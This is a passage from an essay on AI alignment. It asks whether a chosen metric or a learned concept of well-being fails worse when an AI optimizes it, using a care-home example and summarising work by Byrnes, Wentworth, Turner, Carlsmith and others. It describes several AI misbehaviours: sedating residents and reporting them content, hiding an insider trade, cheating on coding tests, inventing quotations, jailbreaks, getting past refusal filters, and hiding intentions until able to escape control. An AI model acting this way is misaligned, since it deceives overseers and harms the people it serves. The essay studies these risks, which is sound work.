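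The plan includes no method for extending a concept sensibly to new cases, a task that AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) calls concept extrapolation. Byrnes writes that as the web of associations splits, the AI will somehow decide what it cares about, and its developers will have no control over the result. He accepts that the AI might stop people from transforming themselves with technology, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for the concept it started with. Elsewhere he imagines an AI that replaces people with an endless version of the computer game The Sims, if that matches its concept better than anything it can do with real people.

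The AI's values could also spread to other things. A system that valued nothing except flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries, so a practical version would have to place some value on whatever helps it succeed. It might later reflect and decide to pursue those useful things at the expense of flourishing. Byrnes thinks this could happen but hopes that a value acquired this way would stay smaller than the one it came from.

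Further learning could equally improve the concept. An AI that counts quiet residents as content might discover that some of them are sedated, and that people who have been sedated often describe the experience as frightening. A complaint count with a fixed definition cannot improve in this way, and what it measures can still change. If relatives start using chatbots to write their complaints, the count might triple in a year when the care stayed the same.

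Byrnes has since given a reason to doubt that a more accurate concept is always closer to the human one. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he considers a family of notions that includes manipulation and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). He thinks people distinguish manipulation from advice by relying on a false intuition that a free choice has no causes behind it. As an AI gets better at modelling people, it will see that everything they want depends on their biology, their circumstances and what others tell them. Suppose it can predict which of three phrasings, only one of them honest, will persuade a resident to accept a cheaper room. It may come to see all three simply as ways of causing her to accept, with no natural line between the honest one and the other two.

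Wentworth disagrees in a comment on the same post. He argues that a general intelligence has to split problems into subproblems, and that the parts working on them must not hijack one another. A capable AI would therefore need some notion of non-manipulation for its own internal use. He guesses that there is a natural one, but admits that his argument gives little idea of what it would be. Byrnes answers that human minds, at least, don't have such separate parts, because a person working on a small problem keeps the larger goal in the background.

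Further learning therefore seems likely to help with the more factual side of well-being, such as pain and sleep, but its effect on notions like manipulation or dignity is harder to predict. Developers who freeze a network after training avoid most of the drift in the concept itself, although the world will keep changing.

### No independent standard

If an AI pursues the complaint count but has an accurate concept of well-being, someone might discover the mismatch by asking it the right question, as METR seems to have done with o3. But an AI that pursues its learned concept of well-being also uses that concept to predict a plan's result, choose the plan and assess what happened. If it classes sedated residents as content, it will predict that sedation will make them content, conclude afterwards that it did, and sincerely report this.

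Byrnes argues that the AI in his plan would not trick itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge that idea by its current concept of flourishing, which gives no value to a comforting false belief. But the AI would judge a proposed correction to that concept by the same standard. If it already believes that sedated residents are doing well, it will expect the correction to make them worse off.

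People also have to judge new cases with the concepts they have, and they seem to manage. Byrnes suggested in 2025 that this is because, for most people, "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When they consider some strange future way of life, they consult their own moral reactions from several angles and apply the phrase accordingly. The concept seems to extend smoothly to new cases because these reactions guide its use, and an AI could have all the associations without the reactions. One reply is that language models already give sensible answers about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes thinks those cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's opinions about it.

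An AI will also have other concepts, such as pain, consent and what a resident's daughter would say, and these could conflict with a mistaken concept of well-being. Such conflicts would help only if the other concepts influenced what the AI did, and they would have no influence in the version of the plan that sets every other value to zero. The lack of an independent standard is therefore a serious objection to giving an AI one overriding concept, but a weaker one to giving it many that can check one another.

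### How different the concepts could be

These arguments would matter much less if an AI's concept of well-being were almost the same as a person's. Yudkowsky thinks the match will depend on the kind of concept. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he expects noticeable overlap in concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind of whoever uses them.

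His example is "easy to understand". Easiness is not a property of the environment, and an AI that has no such thing as effort might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, instead of dividing them into easy and hard. He allows that this concept may be general enough for such an AI to form anyway, but he regards human values as heavily reflective.

If he is right, an AI in the care home would probably agree with the nurses about bedsores and weight loss, but less often about which chairs are comfortable to get out of, and least often about whether a resident feels at home. A manager who tested it mainly on bedsores, because they are easy to measure, would get a misleadingly good result.

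This is milder than the position that Wentworth's post attributes to him. Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's earlier statement that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and works out what would follow if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's own terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Developers could not give such an AI human values, or even get it to follow instructions as people meant them. If it cared about keeping "humans" around, it would mean something else by the word, and would replace people with substitutes that needed fewer resources. Researchers who examined its internals would find only rough correlations with human concepts. The AI would also realize that its goals and people's were bound to diverge, and so would have a reason to hide its intentions until it could act on them.

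Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. But he puts only about 10–20% on Yudkowsky being basically right about how alien the concepts will be. He also calls the scenario oversimplified, because he thinks the more realistic worry is that a translation exists but is long, so developers would need great precision to install it. One commenter raises a good objection to the extreme version, that an AI that could not translate human concepts could not learn from human science either and would have to rediscover it all. Another argues that any AI that predicts people well will represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. That commenter sees no reason to expect the AI to share those values.

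Yudkowsky is also not confident that machine learning could robustly aim an AI at the intended concept, or in any other direction its builders chose, even if the AI had a good enough counterpart of that concept. He guesses that more of the disagreement is about this. Wentworth does not expect ordinary training to aim an AI robustly either. He places his hopes in other methods, such as finding the search process inside an AI and redirecting it toward a chosen target.

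This doubt does not favour chosen metrics. If training cannot reliably make an AI pursue well-being, it probably cannot reliably make one pursue a low complaint count either, and an AI trained on the count might instead pursue some concept that nobody picked. The learned failure would then be more common, but it would not be any worse.

### Sculpting too much or too little

Byrnes's later work puts the two failures at opposite ends of one scale. In 2025 he described training as a process that sculpts an AI's desires to fit a reward function written by its programmers. If the sculpting goes on too long, the desires also come to fit the mistakes in the reward function, which is how a chosen metric fails. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might eventually kidnap people's families to get it. The programmers could stop the sculpting early, but the AI would then face a changing world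 with whatever concepts it desired at that point, and those can fail as learned concepts do.

Byrnes thought that stopping early would make the AI's behaviour harder to foresee. Programmers can read a reward function and work out which strategies would score well on it, but an AI's desires at a given moment may depend on accidents, such as the order in which it learned things. He reported some agreement that too much sculpting would end in an obvious catastrophe. Opinions about too little sculpting ranged from human extinction to a good future that could have been better. Byrnes leaned toward obvious catastrophe there too, but admitted that he had no clear argument for it. His account therefore supports the claim that a learned concept's failure is harder to predict, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it does more harm.

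By the end of the year he disliked both ends of the scale. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he objected that planting a desire in an AI seems to clash with continuous learning and changing conditions, and wrote that "the whole spectrum stinks". He was also unsure whether he still stood by everything he had written about sculpting. He later withdrew one part of it, an intuitive link between stopping early and getting a kind AI. He now thinks stopping by itself leads to things like phobias, such as a fear of spiders that persists after years of encountering harmless ones.

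Byrnes's 2026 notes restate the choice as a dilemma. Suppose a system keeps giving an AI labels for what is good or bad. If the AI keeps updating on the labels, new technology will eventually lead to cases where the labels no longer match what its developers intended, and Goodhart's law applies. If it updates for a while and then stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable. If forced to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating, and he points out that people already live this way. He also hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

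His position is closer to the view that the learned case is worse. He is now much more pessimistic about planting a concept directly than about designing a good reward function. But the rewards he has in mind are modelled on human sympathy and the desire for approval. He does not know how to make an AI that ruthlessly optimizes a target both safe and useful, so he would be unlikely to trust one whose target was a complaint count.

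## The view that the learned case is better

Optimizing for a proxy does nothing to protect what the proxy leaves out. The complaint count leaves out nearly everything that makes for a good life in a care home, while a concept formed from millions of descriptions of people's lives might leave out very little. People who think the learned case is better expect its errors to be mostly errors of emphasis, such as caring slightly too much about safety and slightly too little about privacy. They think such errors would do little harm, even when the AI optimizes hard.

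### A proxy for the proxy

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how an AI could come to pursue a learned concept of human values without anyone designing it to. Developers first train a network only to predict its data, and it forms a simple internal representation of human values because this helps it predict what people do. They then train it on evidence of what people want, and the existing representation becomes its goal.

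The representation has to be simple, because otherwise the later training could not find it. A simulation of every molecule in the care home would contain all the information about the residents' values, but nobody could point to the part that corresponds to them. A network has much less capacity than that simulation would need, so it has to summarize. Wentworth expects it to keep whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it, and to drop details that get lost in noise, such as the position of each cell in a tree. This is why he believes in natural abstractions, and he points out that many different networks have a single neuron or direction for "tree". He thinks human values are part of the information in the concept "human", much as branching patterns are part of the information in "tree". He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction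 will represent human values simply.

Wentworth is less hopeful about the later training, because any data people collect about what they want is a proxy. Suppose the residents' relatives rank care records. An AI could fit the rankings with a rule about the residents' well-being or with a rule about how relatives rank things, including their bias toward cheerful photographs. The rule about relatives fits better because it describes how the data was produced. But if the rankings are noisy enough, the difference may be too small for training to pick up, and the AI already has a concept of well-being to use. It would then use its model of human values as what Wentworth calls "a proxy for our proxy".

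The data must therefore be good enough to pick out well-being but too poor to reveal how people produced the data. Collecting more data could break the second condition, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the two rules disagree about one comparison in 50, and that relatives give the opposite of their usual answer 20% of the time. Each such disagreement then favours the rule about relatives by 1.2 bits of evidence on average. If that rule takes 120 more bits to represent than the ready-made concept, and training favours whichever explanation is shorter overall, the AI will switch to it after about 100 of these disagreements, or 5,000 rankings. If relatives reverse their answers 40% of the time, the switch takes about 51,000 rankings.

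More data of the same kind would therefore make this route less likely to work. Christian and colleagues found that it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the bias their reward models inherited from pretraining. Training on that much data might also remove a good inherited concept.

Wentworth says the window may not exist. He thinks most training objectives are so far from human values that a little data would be enough to distinguish them. Developers might find a better objective by trying many and keeping the AIs that seem to do what people want, but this would also favour AIs that only appear to. If the representation exists, he gives a 10–20% chance that training will produce an AI that uses it in the right way. He therefore puts the approach's overall chance of working at about 10% in the short term, and guesses half that in the long run.

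So he does not predict that alignment will happen by default. If it does, the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values, which he considers a best case. This would be especially valuable if AIs go on to design their successors, since small errors in one generation could grow in the next.

In a later comment he narrowed the claim about shared concepts. He is fairly confident that the inputs to human values, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. An AI in the care home might therefore share the manager's concepts of pain, sleep and friendship but weigh them differently.

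Byrnes, commenting on the same post, thinks 10% is much too high. He agrees that an AI could learn what people mean by "human values" just from hearing them use the phrase. But he calls that usage a mess of contradictions, and expects that an AI maximizing it would produce "lots of performative displays of virtue" and little real improvement. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, found the post insightful but somewhat too optimistic. She argues that a network that has already learned useful features needs fewer examples of what people want, but still needs some. It also needs an assumption about how those examples relate to people's values, and that assumption can be wrong.

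### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the formal argument for richer proxies. It describes the world by a set of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. An AI optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if the optimization converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

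Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out diversity and well-being, and well-being is the hardest of the four to measure. As the system optimizes the proxy, total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with 5 of each, but optimizing the proxy leads to a total of about 14.

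Another theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold if each attribute brings less added benefit, or gets harder to increase, as its level rises. The second is that the minimum level of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions do not explain why proxies fail. He imagines someone who values happiness and beauty equally and optimizes only for happiness, ending with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 units of each, total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, total value has risen slightly from 4. Both cases meet the condition about pushing the world too far, and whether the proxy did harm depends on the starting point and on how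 low beauty could go. The same condition rules out any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and Neth points out that proxies can fail under such measures too.

He suggests a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every achievable world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. When it holds, optimizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing would. The complaint count probably meets this condition, because residents now have some company and it is hard to imagine a home where they have none that would be better overall.

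This gives some support to the view that learned concepts do less harm when they fail, because a concept that leaves out only minor things is less likely to meet Neth's condition. The concept would still have to include everything important, since one that includes 99 of 100 valued features gives the AI as much reason to minimize the hundredth as the complaint count does.

Neth also points out that the model covers only one way a proxy can be wrong. A proxy can instead include all the right features and weigh them badly, or depend on a feature that nobody values but that usually accompanies something people do value.

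### Four features and a budget

A small example shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose residents' well-being is the sum of the square roots of the hours staff spend on comfort, safety, company and privacy. The first hour of company in a day then does more good than the fifth. Apart from the size of the budget, this is the content-recommendation example with each attribute measured by the resources it uses.

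The best plan for 4 staff hours puts one hour into each of the four features and yields a value of 4. A chosen metric that counts only comfort and safety leads the AI to spend two hours on each and none on the others, which yields 2.83. A learned concept includes all four features but weights them 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 instead of 1 each. The AI then spends about 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5 hours on them, which yields 3.90. The largest weight is nearly twice the smallest, yet the mistake reduces the value by only 2.4%. The loss is small because, near the best plan, moving a few minutes from privacy to comfort loses almost exactly as much as it gains.

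However many hours are available, the metric achieves 71% of the best possible value and the concept achieves 98%.

The learned concept could also contain another kind of error. If the training records often showed well-cared-for residents in cheerful photographs, the concept might pick up a spurious term worth 0.05 for every hour staff spend arranging such photographs. At a budget of 4 hours this changes nothing, because another hour of real care adds about ten times as much to the AI's score. But each additional hour of real care adds less than the one before. After 420 hours, another hour adds less than 0.05, so the AI puts every remaining hour into photographs.

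| Staff hours | Best possible value | Metric counting two features | Concept with wrong weights | Same concept plus the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.83 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 400 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 800 | 56.6 | 40.0 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 141 | 195 | 40 |

With 10,000 hours, the AI spends 9,580 of them on photographs and achieves a value of 40, while the crude metric achieves 141. The ranking has reversed, and no trial with a budget under 420 hours would have shown any sign of this. A smaller extra term only postpones the problem. If the term were worth 0.01 per hour, value would stop rising at 200 instead of 40, and the metric would overtake the concept at 20,000 hours.

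The reversal depends on several assumptions. One is that photographs never lose their appeal to the AI, while everything else does. If the extra term were 0.05 times the square root of the hours spent on photographs, the concept would still achieve 195 with 10,000 hours. Another is that taking photographs uses hours that would otherwise go to real care. If volunteers took them, the staff could keep caring for the residents.

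The example also favors the metric, which counts only two things, both of which matter. If it had the same extra term as the concept, it would achieve only 20, half as much as the concept. Real metrics are often worse than that. People care about the number of complaints, for example, only as a sign of something else, so a system optimizing it might spend nothing on comfort or safety if it found a cheaper way to keep residents quiet.

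Finally, when value is a sum of square roots, an omission does limited harm. A resident with no company loses that part of her well-being, but enough comfort can make up for it. If value is instead the sum of the logarithms of the hours, nothing can make up for a complete lack of company, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The metric then produces a value of minus infinity at every budget. With 10,000 hours, the concept with the extra term achieves only 11.9 out of a possible 31.3, but it leaves each feature with between 14 and 26 hours.

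Even then, the comparison depends on how low the omitted features can go. Suppose some company and privacy occur without any effort from staff. If each is worth a hundredth of an hour, the metric achieves 7.8 and the concept is still ahead. If each is worth a tenth of an hour, the metric achieves 12.4 and is slightly ahead. Neth's point about minimum levels therefore applies to the comparison between proxies as well as to the harm from a single proxy.

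### Rewarding the means

The case for the learned concept is much weaker if learning tends to introduce extra terms with constant returns. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that a common way of training reward models does something similar. People often choose an option because of what it will lead to. For example, relatives may prefer care plans that begin with a physiotherapy assessment because assessments help residents walk again. A reward model fitted to their choices can end up rewarding the assessment itself.

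Their example has three situations: an ordinary one with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with some large reward. If the goal's reward is 100, and the agent then spends about 100 steps in the ordinary situation before it reaches the stepping stone again, the full cycle earns about 0.97 per step. If the proxy is exactly right except that it gives the stepping stone a reward of 5, one twentieth of the goal's, then under the proxy the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there permanently and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst result possible. In the care home, this would be an AI that assesses residents endlessly and never gets them walking.

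Marklund and colleagues also prove that the error can arise when people choose sincerely. The usual training method assumes that people judge only what happens in the short sequences they compare. If each sequence is a single step and people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is, even with unlimited data. With longer sequences, it learns some mixture of the two. The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-situation example, and they leave a more general one to future work.

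This also counts against hand-written rewards, since programmers often reward stepping stones deliberately to speed up training. Wentworth's route might partly avoid the error, because the concept would form while the network was learning to predict rather than while it was fitting people's choices. Further training on rankings could still attach value to assessments or photographs.

People can also revise a chosen metric, which a comparison that treats the metric as fixed leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a crude proxy can lead to the best outcome if people keep changing what it counts and the AI leaves everything else alone. In the four-hour example, suppose optimizing the metric has given comfort and safety two hours each. If the manager then has the AI optimize comfort and company, holding safety and privacy fixed, it will move one hour from comfort to company. If she then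 does the same with safety and privacy, the home has the best possible plan, although the metric never counted more than two things at once.

Neth objects that she would need to measure every feature in turn and know which ones currently matter most, and that someone who could do this would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. That requires only a general sense of how the residents are doing. But he notes that the harm may be delayed, or hard to tell apart from harm with another cause.

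### Is value fragile?

Even a very rich concept may not be safe, according to an older argument in Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. He claims that losing any one of several dimensions of human value would make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done either. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he is not sure this is possible.

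These examples fit the logarithmic version of the care home case. Adding the logarithms of the hours ranks plans in the same order as multiplying the hours together, and a product is zero if any factor is zero. If value behaves like a product, a concept that leaves out one feature in a hundred can do as badly as a metric that leaves out 98.

But all three of Yudkowsky's examples are omissions. They do not show that it would be disastrous to care about novelty 20% too little, and in the example with logarithms, the concept's wrong weights lose very little value at any budget. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) uses the term "value fragility" for a broader claim, that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. Whether a difference is slight in the relevant sense depends on its kind. In the care home example, a wrong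 weight loses a small and constant share of the value, a missing feature may lose a little or all of it, and a spurious term may lose nothing until the budget is large and then nearly everything.

Giving a feature a very small weight has almost the same effect as omitting it. If the learned concept gave company a weight of 0.01, the AI would leave residents with almost no company. So the reply to Yudkowsky works only if the concept gives every important feature a reasonable weight.

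A network trained on human writing is quite likely to represent some features of human values. Boredom appears throughout that writing, so the network will almost certainly represent it. It is less clear whether boredom is part of the concept that guides the AI's choices. No care record describes a resident living the same excellent day a thousand times, so training on those records would not correct a concept of well-being in which repetition doesn't matter. An AI with such a concept could write perceptively about boredom and still give every resident the same day over and over.

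### The evidence from current models

The optimistic view has gained supporters as language models have improved. Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that later training quickly pushes them toward the good. He also co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, so he knows the reasons to expect otherwise. He reports that as developers have applied more reinforcement learning, models have only become better at following developers' intentions.

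Much of his evidence concerns apparent misbehaviour that he thinks reflects what the model believed its users wanted. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid it. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites a study in which training a model against a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He expects each generation of well-behaved models to help supervise the next.

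Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document. The model apparently could not read the scan and invented quotations that were just what he had hoped to find. He saw this as a sign that training had rewarded answers that look good. A third reader thought ordinary hallucination was enough to explain the invented quotations, since they would naturally resemble what the user asked for.

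If the first reading of the invented quotations is right, "looks good to the user" is an extra term much like the photographs. Ordinary good behaviour would be weak evidence against such a term, because most of what people have asked of models so far is like the small-budget trials, where the concepts with and without the extra term lead to identical plans. Good behaviour is strong evidence against the idea that these models pursue something unrelated to human values, and it suggests that the weights in their concepts are roughly right.

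The economics blogger Nicholas Decker also expects alignment by default, but for a different reason. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, he argues that developers will keep correcting whatever goes wrong, much as aviation engineers fixed one fault after another without needing a general theory of crashes. He does not claim that models learn human values during pretraining.

Scott Alexander's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* (2026) replies that correcting a visible mistake does not reveal what the system learned from the correction. A child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits may learn that stealing is wrong, or he may learn to fear his parents, to dislike biscuits, or not to get caught. Any of these lessons would stop him from stealing biscuits while someone is watching. In the care home, correcting the AI whenever a relative noticed a sedated resident could improve its concept of well-being,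 or teach it to sedate people between visits. Alexander adds that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had already been through ordinary alignment training.

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) presents a different objection. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Andreoletti points out that alignment by default requires it to be easy both to train an aligned persona (the character a model adopts in conversation) and to make that persona dominant even when users try to bring out a different one. He regards jailbreaks as strong evidence that the persona is not dominant enough, but only weak evidence that it is not aligned. A model could therefore have a very good concept of well-being that usually guides its actions, and still sedate a whole ward in response to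 a jailbreak.

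## Two views that reject the comparison

The arguments so far mostly depend on two assumptions. The first is that the AI will search hard for whatever scores highest on its proxy, and the second is that there is a fixed human latent that the proxy can match or miss. Some writers on alignment reject the first assumption and others reject the second. If either group is right, it matters less whether people chose the proxy or an AI learned it.

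### Caring about work and caring about approval

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the trouble comes from building an AI that looks for the plan with the highest score, no matter what does the scoring. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner (2022) imagines a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She could make him care either about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work or about working hard. Turner calls the son in the first case evaluation-child and in the second value-child.

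The two would behave alike on most days. But evaluation-child wants a high rating, so as he gets cleverer he will look for plans that his mother would overrate. For example, she might overrate a plan partly because she finds the gym teacher attractive. He will do real work only if she judges every plan he can think of correctly. Turner considers that requirement hopeless, and is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an AI as intelligent as the one it evaluates.

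Value-child has no reason to fool anyone. In Turner's account of his first day, his friends start talking about a computer game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through his maths class and learn less, so he finds an excuse to leave. Caring about work has influenced which plans occur to him, and he chooses from only a few. He never searches all possible plans for the one that best fits his idea of hard work, so that idea doesn't have to be right about all of them.

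This division applies to both chosen metrics and learned concepts. Suppose one care plan in a million falls in a proxy's failure region and gets a top score. An AI that considers three ordinary plans has about a three-in-a-million chance of encountering one. An AI that compares ten million plans is almost certain to find one and choose it, whether the score comes from the complaint count or from the AI's own concept of well-being.

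Turner regards a value as a large collection of influences on decisions. Someone who loves candy may have thousands of these influences. He reaches for candy when he sees it, plans to get some when he is hungry, and salivates at the word. If he stopped salivating at the word, he would still love candy. Turner adds that such a collection is not a number to maximize. Anyone who tried to trigger all these responses as strongly as possible would probably end up with some bizarre stimulus instead of a life with plenty of candy in it.

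An AI that can think about its own thinking would also have a reason to avoid its blind spots. If it wants diamonds, it will expect that simulating a malicious superintelligence could get it deceived and leave it with fewer diamonds, so it will work on its manufacturing methods instead. Some of the optimizer's curse remains. Turner says that if he is grumpy while considering one of three research projects, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal.

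### Missing rules and wrong rules

Readers of these posts raised several objections. One was that something must generate the handful of plans. If training has shaped an AI to propose only plans that score well, much of the search has happened before the AI starts comparing them.

Another objection was that the mother might not get value-child. She might get a boy who values taking on difficult work, so he enrolls in increasingly hard courses and his grades keep falling. Similarly, developers who mean to reward an AI for making diamonds may once reward it for a picture of diamonds, and part of the AI may then want pictures. Turner replied that values needn't be perfect, since an AI that lost one of its many diamond-related rules would still make diamonds. His critic agreed about lost rules but worried that wrong rules would direct all of the AI's planning ability toward the wrong thing.

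The earlier staff-hours example suggests that both views are partly right. Slightly wrong weights made the outcome only a few percent worse, while a small liking for cheerful photographs eventually took up nearly all the hours. A care-home AI that lacks a rule about arranging visits will probably still find other ways to give residents company. But an AI that has picked up the liking for photographs has a new goal, and may get better at pursuing it.

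The same critic described a subtler problem. Suppose an AI finds a way to make diamonds with less energy but a few impurities, and it isn't sure whether the results still count as diamonds. With a large fleet of factories, even a saving of 0.001% is worth having, so the AI has a reason to find out how impure a diamond can be. It is then testing the limits of its own concept, even though it isn't trying to fool itself. Similarly, an AI that had to cut the care home's costs might ask how little company a resident can have and still be doing well.

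Turner accepts that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it valued the wrong things and optimized the whole future. If his argument is right, a learned concept doesn't need to be as accurate, but it could still be about the wrong thing.

### Refusing an action

Another way to avoid the search is to give AIs as few long-term goals as possible. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of strange drives. They argue that the world that best satisfied those drives would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create it. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile when an AI optimizes the long-term future. But he thinks developers should aim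 for AIs that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

A motive to refuse an action works differently from a goal. An honest person asks whether what she is about to say is a lie. If it is, she doesn't say it, even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. Once she has ruled out lies, she chooses among her remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible.

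Carlsmith compares filtering to recognizing cats in unfamiliar photographs, and maximizing to producing the most catlike image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, especially on images altered to fool them, but they are reliable enough for many practical uses. He suspects that maximizing needs a more accurate concept of a cat, because it puts the concept under optimization pressure.

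He then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a learned concept that matches honesty throughout training but diverges from it in some other cases. The second AI may still be honest in every unfamiliar situation it meets. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, but someone who trusts Sally to be honest in an emergency needn't expect Bob to lie in the same emergency.

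Even an AI that learned a slightly wrong concept of honesty, and tried to satisfy it as fully as possible, might do no more than behave oddly. Ambitious long-term goals tend to give an AI a reason to gather power, but maximizing some quality of its next action usually doesn't. Carlsmith has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that corrigibility is fragile.

### When a goal pushes against the filter

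He is less comfortable when the AI also has a demanding goal, such as making money over ten years, though he accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue one. If lying is the easiest way to reach the goal, an AI that refuses to lie will tend to find something close to lying that its filter lets through. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

A goal can greatly change how reliable a filter needs to be, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the care-home AI rejects every plan it recognizes as improper sedation, but misses one case in a thousand. If one in a hundred of the plans it considers involves improper sedation, and nothing makes it favour those plans, about one in 100,000 of the plans it carries out will drug somebody improperly. Now suppose the manager also tells it to cut staff costs. Improper sedation cuts them very effectively,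 so the AI tries 10,000 plans that use it. If the filter's misses are random, about ten of these will get through, and the AI will prefer them to anything more expensive.

Users who attempt jailbreaks apply similar pressure from outside, by trying one prompt after another.

Making the concept perfectly human would not solve this. Carlsmith points out that, on the traditional argument for AI risk, even an AI with ideal human scruples would take over if it had enough ways of doing so, because it would find one that violated none of those scruples. He adds that if the filter has too little weight, the AI will override it when the stakes are high. With too much weight, the AI may become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of lying and be of little use. And if its understanding of the world changes deeply enough, its old concept of lying may no longer apply in the same way.

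One commenter thinks Carlsmith underestimates the problem for AIs that plan well. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well until it could escape control, so its good behaviour would be little evidence of how it would act later. The commenter expects training to add refusals to an AI's planning without changing its goals. An AI with a task to finish would then see the operator's ability to stop it as an obstacle. People keep to their rules partly because of how they want to see themselves, and the commenter doubts that current training gives AIs an equally deep motive.

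Carlsmith's opposing evidence is that current training produces good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. He thinks it plausible that current models have strange concepts. If they do, strange concepts are compatible with decent behaviour outside the training cases. This is weaker evidence about the commenter's case, which concerns what an AI does once it can escape control.

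He also concedes that alien concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, a main objection from those who think the learned case is worse. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on these concepts to stop smarter-than-human AIs from seeking power. If developers have to rely on such concepts in earlier systems, he wants them to move quickly to something better, with those systems' help.

If Turner and Carlsmith are right, much of the original question becomes which kind of proxy makes the better filter. The manager could write a rule that rejects any plan to sedate a resident who has no diagnosis that calls for it. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it lets through plans that rely on false diagnoses, like those in the American nursing homes, and plans to make residents drowsy with sherry. A learned concept of mistreatment would probably catch both, but nobody could list what it misses.

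She doesn't have to choose between the rule and the concept, because an AI can reject any plan that fails either one. If the rule misses one bad plan in ten, the concept misses one in a thousand, and the misses are unrelated, only one bad plan in 10,000 gets past both. An AI that searched for gaps would still look for the plans that both miss.

### No fixed target

A lifelong vegetarian with dementia moves into a care home, where she starts asking for sausages and clearly enjoys them. Before she fell ill, people could judge her values either by what she had said and done over seventy years or by what she currently asked for and enjoyed, and reach the same answer. Now the first method implies that serving her sausages wrongs her, while the second implies that refusing them does.

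Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AIs could learn human values, thinks human values are like this in general. Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in a sequence on Goodhart's law, argues that nobody can read a person's values directly off her brain. A human being is a physical system, and anyone inferring values from it has to decide what counts as part of the person, how to handle her saying different things at different times, and how to extend her preferences to new situations. Even someone who knew the exact state of her brain would have to make these decisions, and could reasonably make them in more than one way.

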